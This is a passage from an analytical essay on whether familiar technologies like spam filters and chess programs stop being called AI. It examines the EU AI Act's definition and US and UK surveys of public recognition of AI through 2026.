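None of the four cases includes a controlled test of the mechanism claim, and the anecdotes support different conclusions. Parnas recalls a box that a graduate student named Robert Dupchak built around 1964 to play penny matching, a guessing game in which each player secretly chooses heads or tails. It consistently beat everyone, so players thought it must be very intelligent. It only stored its opponent's past moves and played as if patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew this could beat it.

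ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw its rules would realize it understood nothing. According to Bender, he was shocked by how people related to it. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and psychologists talked excitedly about offering therapy this way. Parnas writes that some users knew ELIZA was a machine and still wanted its advice, but that nobody who examined the code would call it intelligent. Both observations can be true because users could know ELIZA was a machine without having read its rules.

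Hawley, a physicist, reproduced the calculations of a small neural network in a spreadsheet. His enthusiasm faded somewhat, mostly because the work was tedious. When he showed the original program to students two years later, he felt much the same wonder as before. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that explaining how a program works does not always remove the sense of wonder.

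### Whether the critics were right

People who deny that a successful program is intelligent may have a good reason. Chess seemed a good test of intelligence because only clever people played it well. Then programmers found that a program could play well by searching quickly through possible moves, without being able to do anything else, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess was a poor test.

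The ratios in a naive Bayes filter show why. If researchers expect 90 percent of intelligent programs to pass a test, but only 5 percent of unintelligent ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is intelligent by 18. If they later discover a simple trick that lets 90 percent of unintelligent programs pass too, the ratio falls to 1 and a pass is no longer evidence of intelligence. The penny-matching box and ELIZA were early signs that this could happen.

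A defender of AI can reply that no result could change the minds of critics who discard every test once a machine passes it. That would be a fair complaint about the people Tesler had in mind. Critics can answer it by specifying a test in advance and explaining why no simple trick would pass it. Their argument also concerns only whether a program is intelligent, so someone can call a chess program AI because AI researchers developed it and still believe that it does not think.

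### Bender's objection

Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In 1956 it covered programming languages, neural networks and the theory of computation, among other things. By 2025 people were applying it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match faces and generate text. In her view, grouping these programs is part of the marketing, because it suggests that a single technology can do all of this.

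If she is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a technique has stopped being AI, because AI was never a fixed category. Her view would most weaken the claim that successful techniques leave AI, which assumes that one field produced the successes and deserves the credit. Speech recognition, for example, grew out of both IBM's engineering and research that the government funded as AI.

This objection doesn't refute the familiarity claim, which is only about how people use a word. Researchers can count how often newspapers apply "AI" to chess programs even if the term has no good definition. But Bender's list is evidence against the claim, because it includes chess, transcription and translation, which had supposedly lost the label.

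She also says that these are all separate, purpose-built systems. That has become less accurate, since general language models now translate and form part of several leading speech recognizers. Chess programs and most spam filters still fit her description.

### The label comes back

Since 2022, companies have applied the AI label to spam filters, translation and spelling correction, all of which had been in use for years. This should not happen if familiarity removes the label, because these products have only become more familiar. Use of the label had already begun to widen by 2019, when Hawley wrote that people were rebranding long-established methods of data analysis as machine learning, and therefore as AI, often to take advantage of the hype. Even curve fitting, which many people had not regarded as AI, had become part of the discussion.

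If the AI effect occurs only when AI has a bad reputation, as its supporters could reply, then reputation explains the change rather than familiarity. They could also say that companies rather than the public brought the label back, but only evidence about the public can settle that.

Machine learning researchers may have had little say in whether their work was called AI. Artzi writes in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* that the label came to their community from outside, through funding initiatives and publicity. Haigh puts more emphasis on the specialists' own return to a name everyone knew. Neither explanation depends on how familiar the products were.

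### The European Union's definition

Lawmakers need a definition of AI that does not change with popular usage. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. Such a system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on applying this definition, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

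The table applies the definition to a naive Bayes spam filter and to hand-written rules that look for forbidden words.

| Part of the definition | Naive Bayes filter | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes |
| Works with some autonomy | Yes, it sorts mail unattended | Yes, it sorts mail unattended |
| Adapts after deployment (optional) | Only if it keeps learning from new mail | No |
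| Infers how to produce its outputs | Yes, from labeled messages | No, a person wrote every rule |
| Influences its environment | Yes, it moves messages | Yes, it moves messages |
| AI system under the Act? | Yes | No |

Whether a spam filter counts as AI under the Act depends on whether it makes inferences. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. It includes some hand-built software, such as expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge, but a filter that only checks for forbidden words does no such reasoning. A filter that combines learned and hand-written rules, as Gmail's did, would count because part of it learns.

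The Commission's guidelines use a spam filter trained on labeled mail as an example of an AI system. The Commission also gives spam filters as an example of minimal-risk AI, for which the Act introduces no special rules, so calling a spam filter AI places very little regulatory burden on its maker under the Act.

Two filters that do the same thing can be classified differently under this definition. Graham's rule of flagging any message with the word "click" was not AI, because he thought of it himself. If a program had picked the word by comparing counts in spam and wanted mail, it would have inferred the rule. Even then the filter might not qualify, because the guidelines exclude some very simple prediction systems that use basic statistics.

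Logistic regression is harder to classify. The guidelines mention it in a passage that excludes software for improving or speeding up established optimization methods. But a spam filter that uses logistic regression can learn from labeled mail, as the filter in the Commission's example does. The exclusion probably does not cover such a filter, since the filter's purpose is to sort messages, but the wording is ambiguous.

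The guidelines also exclude chess programs that search through moves and evaluate positions with hand-written rules of thumb, without learning from data. This is largely consistent with what IBM said about Deep Blue in 1997. But the guidelines' definition covers speech recognizers that learn their probabilities from recordings, which is contrary to IBM's position on speech.

One passage in the guidelines resembles the claim that AI stops being called AI once it is familiar. It says that many years of established use can be a sign that software that helps with optimization does only basic data processing and is not AI. The guidelines do not extend this exemption to spam filters, which have been in everyday use for more than twenty years.

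## What the public recognized as AI

A spam filter trained on labeled mail counts as AI under European law, but only about half of Americans recognized spam filters as AI when the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 11,004 adults from December 12 to 18, 2022. The survey began less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most people had not tried ChatGPT yet, so their answers mainly reflect what they knew about AI before such chatbots became familiar.

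### Six everyday examples

In *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) reported the answers to six multiple-choice questions. Each question offered four choices, only one of which Pew counted as using AI, plus a "not sure" option. For email, the four choices were marking a message as read, sending it at a scheduled time, sorting mail by date, and categorizing a message as spam. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

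| Use of AI | Right | Wrong | Not sure | Right, minus likely lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyze exercise and sleep | 68% | 10% | 22% | 65% |
| Chatbots that answer customers' questions | 65% | 14% | 20% | 60% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% | 15% | 20% | 59% |
| Security cameras that send an alert about an unrecognized person | 62% | 16% | 21% | 57% |
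| Playlist recommendations | 57% | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Spam filtering | 51% | 22% | 27% | 44% |

Spam filtering came last, although people had relied on it for about twenty years. This is probably because a spam filter mostly works by hiding messages, whereas recommendations appear on the screen as suggestions.

Thirty percent of people got all six right, 38 percent got three to five right, and 31 percent got two or fewer. If knowing one answer made nobody more likely to know another, the share with a perfect score would be much lower:

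0.68 × 0.65 × 0.64 × 0.62 × 0.57 × 0.51 ≈ 0.05

People who recognized AI in one product tended to recognize it in the others. They probably applied a general idea of what AI does to each question, rather than knowing separate facts about email and music.

Some respondents may have picked up that idea from the survey, because an earlier question had told everyone that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. Pew's answers are also open to dispute, since some customer-service chatbots in 2022 followed hand-written scripts and a person could reasonably not count them as AI.

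Recognition rose sharply with education. Fifty-three percent of people with a postgraduate degree got all six right, compared with 14 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school. The share also rose with internet use, from 6 percent of people who went online about once a day or less to 38 percent of those online almost constantly. The heaviest users of these products were therefore more likely to recognize the AI in them, though they may also have been younger and better educated.

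### How much guessing could add

A person who guesses at random among four answers is right a quarter of the time. If everyone who chose a wrong answer about email was guessing, then the 22 percent who were wrong split evenly among three answers, and about as many people landed on the right answer by luck as on each wrong one:

share who knew = 51 − 22 ÷ 3 ≈ 44 percent

The wrong answers did not split evenly, however. Thirteen percent chose scheduled sending, 5 percent chose marking a message as read, and 4 percent chose sorting by date. If most of those who chose scheduling believed it used AI, then only about 4 or 5 percent of people guessed each answer at random, and 46 or 47 percent knew about spam. If many people instead ruled out the other two answers and guessed between scheduling and spam, as many as 13 percent were right by luck, and as few as 38 percent knew.

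Guessing therefore added between 4 and 13 points. It would have added more without the "not sure" option. If the 27 percent who chose it and the 1 percent who skipped the question had all guessed at random, another 7 percent would have been right, bringing the total to 58 percent. Women chose "not sure" more often than men on every question, so part of the gap in perfect scores, 38 percent for men and 23 percent for women, may come from men being more willing to guess.

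Such a correction can't account for the possibility that people worked out the right answer by comparing the options. The question implied that exactly one of the four things used AI, so someone who had never thought about spam filters could reason that recognizing spam takes more judgment than sorting by date. Fewer people would probably have mentioned spam filters if Pew had asked where they encountered AI without listing options.

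### "Two-thirds unaware"

In a later survey, the polling company Gallup and Telescope, a foundation that promotes responsible technology, questioned 3,975 US adults from November 26 to December 4, 2024. Gallup (2025) reported that only 36 percent said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, while 99 percent had used at least one of six products that Gallup counted as AI-enabled. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists the six as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media.

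Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans were unaware that they used AI. Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, explains that Gallup inferred this from separate questions about AI use and about particular products. Since 99 percent of adults had used at least one of the products and 36 percent reported using AI, at least 63 percent had used one of the products without reporting any use of AI.

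Calling these people unaware assumes that Gallup's classification is correct and that anyone who disagrees lacks information. According to Tech Brew (2025), the survey defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". This definition is loose, since a pocket calculator can do long division, which once required human intelligence.

The six products also mix learned systems with other software. In 2024 the forecast in a weather app still came largely from physics-based simulations of the atmosphere. A streaming service uses a learned system to recommend films, but someone who opens it only to watch the next episode of a series may ignore the recommendations. A navigation app may predict traffic from past data, but conventional code finds the shortest route on a map. Someone who knew this could use three of these products in a week and reasonably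 say that they had not used AI.

The 63 percent therefore includes people who did not know that a program was learning from data and people who knew roughly what the program did but did not call it AI. Ellyn Maese of Gallup told Axios that there was "a lot of confusion" between what is "just a computer program" and what is "truly AI and intelligent". But AI systems are computer programs, and the people who build them have disagreed for decades about which programs count as AI.

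News reports and later summaries presented the figure as more certain than it was. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* states that only 36 percent of people "realize that these products use AI", which is not what the 36 percent had said. Tech Brew reversed the result and wrote that 64 percent had reported using products with AI.

Pew's results show how much the wording of a question affects the answers. In August 2024, three months before Gallup's survey, 57 percent of US adults told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Gallup's figure should have been higher, because using AI once in the past week was enough for a yes, but it was 21 points lower. Perhaps "interact with AI" brings more to mind than "use an AI-enabled product", or perhaps Pew's request for "just your impression" encouraged people to include things they were unsure about.

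In Gallup's comparison of individual products, most people recognized that assistants such as Siri and Alexa use AI, but fewer recognized it in weather apps, maps and streaming services, according to Jones. The assistants' names, voices and advertising probably helped people recognize them as AI.

### Evidence from before ChatGPT

In January and February 2016, interviewers for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, visited 978 people at home across the United Kingdom to ask about machine learning. Only 9 percent had heard the term "machine learning", according to Robohub's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society*, but 76 percent had heard of computers that recognize speech and answer questions, according to DataEthics.

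Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), which covers the survey and the group discussions that followed, reports that most participants had come across some uses of machine learning but generally did not know that companies already used it to tailor online advertising. A common reaction was that people are too unique for machines to understand. Participants showed little interest in how the technology worked, but wanted to know who was using it and why.

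The 9 percent figure measures recognition of the term "machine learning", which technology companies preferred at the time. When Google announced in 2015 that machine learning helped to filter Gmail, the term would have been unfamiliar to most British readers. The 76 percent who had heard of speech recognition did not necessarily know that the software learned from recordings.

Facebook's software selects and ranks the friends' posts that appear in each user's News Feed. In interviews with 40 users, published in 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues avoided the problem of names by asking whether people knew that any selection took place, and 25 did not. The researchers then showed each user the posts that the software had left out. Some users had assumed that friends whose posts they never saw were not posting, or were hiding posts from them.

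These people plainly had not noticed the software, whatever they would have called it. But the study was small, and its participants were not a random sample. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for a share of 25 out of 40. The result also does not directly show whether people noticed spam filters, which have always had a visible folder.

Names can nevertheless affect what people think of a system they do know about. In 2022 Markus Langer and colleagues published two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they described a decision-making system using different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term changed how complex participants thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. People may therefore answer a survey about "AI" differently from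 one about "computer programs", even if both cover the same software.

### Where people got their idea of AI

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 online survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. The survey deliberately left AI undefined. In an earlier US trial with 1,300 people, adding a definition had made little difference to the answers that followed.

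People could name several places where they had learned about AI:

| Source | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Social media | 45% |
| Television reports and commentary | 42% |
| Films or television shows | 40% |
| Magazine or online articles | 32% |
| Family and friends | 31% |
| Using products that have AI | 13% |

Films and television shows were three times as common a source as products. But people can name a product as a source only if they know it contains AI, so the 13 percent figure does not measure how much people learned from these products without realizing it.

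Kelley and colleagues also asked what feelings AI brought to mind and sorted the open-ended answers into groups. The largest group, 24 percent, described AI as futuristic, often mentioning robots or films. Only 12 percent described it as useful. One Australian could think only of chess programs. Another mentioned computers that recognize faces and fingerprints, and wrote, "Everywhere we look there are examples of artificial intelligence around us."

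South Koreans often mentioned assistants and home automation, and 19 percent of them called AI useful, compared with 7 percent of Americans. They were also the most likely to describe AI as futuristic, at 38 percent, twice the American share. This suggests that everyday experience had not replaced the image from films, and that people can think of AI as both a household convenience and something from the future. The online panels represented the general population less well in Brazil, India and Nigeria than in the richer countries.

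### What people mean by AI in 2026

In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 US adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind. The table gives a selection of their answers from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| First type of AI named | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
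| Search engines | 3% |
| Virtual assistants | 2% |
| Driverless cars | Less than 0.5% |

Chatbots, generated media and language models together account for 42 percent of the answers. Spam filters, translation and face recognition have no categories of their own, though a few people may have named them in the 16 percent that Pew classed as "other".

Pew had not asked this question before, so the result cannot show that chatbots have narrowed the meaning of AI. The first example people think of also doesn't show what else they would include in a category. Someone asked to name a bird may think first of a robin and still know that a penguin is a bird.

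The same survey offers some evidence that people's idea of AI had not narrowed completely. Sixty-six percent of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only 34 percent used chatbots that often, so at least 32 percent must have been counting something else. They could have been counting older products such as recommendation systems, or the AI summaries above search results, which 60 percent said they read. Those summaries are also machine-written text, so people may have narrowed AI to programs that generate text and pictures, but not to chatbots alone.

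If chatbots had caused people to stop counting older products, reported contact with AI might have fallen at first and risen again as more people used chatbots. Pew's results from Gottfried and colleagues and the 2022 survey show roughly this pattern:

| Date | Interact with AI at least several times a week | Use or have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 55% | |
| July 2023 | | 18% |
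| February 2024 | 49% | 23% |
| August 2024 | 57% | |
| February–March 2025 | | 34% |
| June 2025 | 63% | |
| February 2026 | 66% | 44% |

A drop in actual use is unlikely to explain the fall between 2022 and early 2024, since more people were trying ChatGPT and few can have given up email or streaming. The public's idea of AI may have narrowed. Pew may also have left out the question that described AI as learning to recognize speech or pictures, which is missing from its published results for February 2024. Without that question, people would have had no reminder to count such products. Since both explanations are plausible, this single low result is weak evidence that the meaning changed.

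Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the change through metaphors in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and kept 11,790 answers. They measured how human-like each metaphor was by replacing "AI" with a pronoun and using a language model to compare the sentence's probability with "he" or "she" to its probability with "it". "AI is a teacher" scores as human-like because "he is a teacher" is far more likely than "it is a teacher".

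By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34 percent over the period, and a similar measure of warmth rose by 41 percent. More people may have been thinking of chatbots, since few would compare a spam filter to a friend. People who already had chatbots in mind could also have grown fonder of them. The study began half a year after ChatGPT's release, so it has no metaphors from before the release for comparison.

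The way the researchers measured "AI use" is itself evidence that the term had narrowed. They asked about seven generative tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney, and one company that makes such tools. Participants could add others, but someone who used Google Translate every day and didn't think to write it in would have counted as not using AI.

Americans have become more familiar with the term. The share who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26 percent in December 2022 to 48 percent in February 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70 percent consider themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it, up from 64 percent in 2024. Neither question tests whether people recognize a spam filter as AI, and someone who learned about AI from chatbots could feel more knowledgeable without doing better on Pew's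 quiz.

### Did quiet use make ChatGPT a surprise?

These surveys are relevant to a common account of how the public came to see AI. In this account, people used machine learning systems for decades without noticing them, so they took their idea of AI from films and news. ChatGPT then surprised them because they thought AI had only just arrived. Each of these things could have happened without causing the next.

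The evidence for wide use is strong. In autumn 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 US adults by mail and found that 85 percent used at least one of six products with elements of AI. Navigation apps were used by 84 percent, streaming services by 72 percent and phone assistants by 47 percent. This list has the same definition problem as the 2024 list, but the case for wide use does not depend on it, because anyone who had a payment card or an email account by then almost certainly relied on a learned system.

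Public recognition of AI was low for some products but not for others. About half of Americans could identify spam filtering as AI in 2022, and roughly two-thirds could identify a customer-service chatbot. Recognition may well have been lower for check readers, card scoring and mail sorting, which customers had even less opportunity to notice, but neither Pew nor Gallup asked about them.

There is also good evidence that people got their picture of AI from sources other than these products, but not that they did so because they had overlooked the products. Films and news reports might have dominated anyway, since robots turning on their makers are a more dramatic subject than email sorting. The South Korean answers are evidence against the idea that noticing AI in everyday products would have displaced the futuristic picture.

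Surprise at ChatGPT is the step with the least evidence, because none of these surveys measured it. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI shows attention, and it rose gradually, reaching only 33 percent by the summer of 2023. To measure surprise, researchers would have had to ask people before November 2022 what they thought a computer could do, then ask the same people again after they had tried ChatGPT. In December 2022, Pew found that 31 percent of people who recognized all six examples of AI were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 42 percent of those who recognized two or fewer. But a person can be worried without being surprised, and the two groups also differed in education and income.

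A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT was a new kind of product. Earlier systems each did one job, such as reading a digit or sorting mail into two folders. ChatGPT accepted almost any request in ordinary language and could answer with an essay, a recipe or a computer program. Knowing exactly how naive Bayes sorts mail gave a person no reason to expect such a system.

The survey results fit this explanation better. Voice assistants and customer-service chatbots, the older products most like ChatGPT, were among those that people most readily recognized as AI. Nearly half of US adults were already using a voice assistant on their phones in 2017. If ChatGPT surprised them, it was probably because it could do so much more than Siri, not because they had never knowingly used AI. However, ChatGPT had been out for nearly two weeks when Pew asked about chatbots, and the publicity may have raised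 the number of right answers.

Both explanations could be partly right. The product's novelty may explain why people were impressed, and their failure to notice older systems may explain why some of them date the beginning of AI to 2022. If people were surprised because they had overlooked older systems, those who had recognized AI in their email and playlists should have been less surprised than those who had not. If they were surprised because the product was novel, the two groups should have been about equally surprised, at least among people with similar education.

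An experiment could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of a group about the machine-learning systems they already use, then letting everyone try a chatbot for the first time and comparing the two halves' reactions. It would be hard to run in the United States now, because 87 percent of adults had heard of chatbots by February 2026 and about half were using them.
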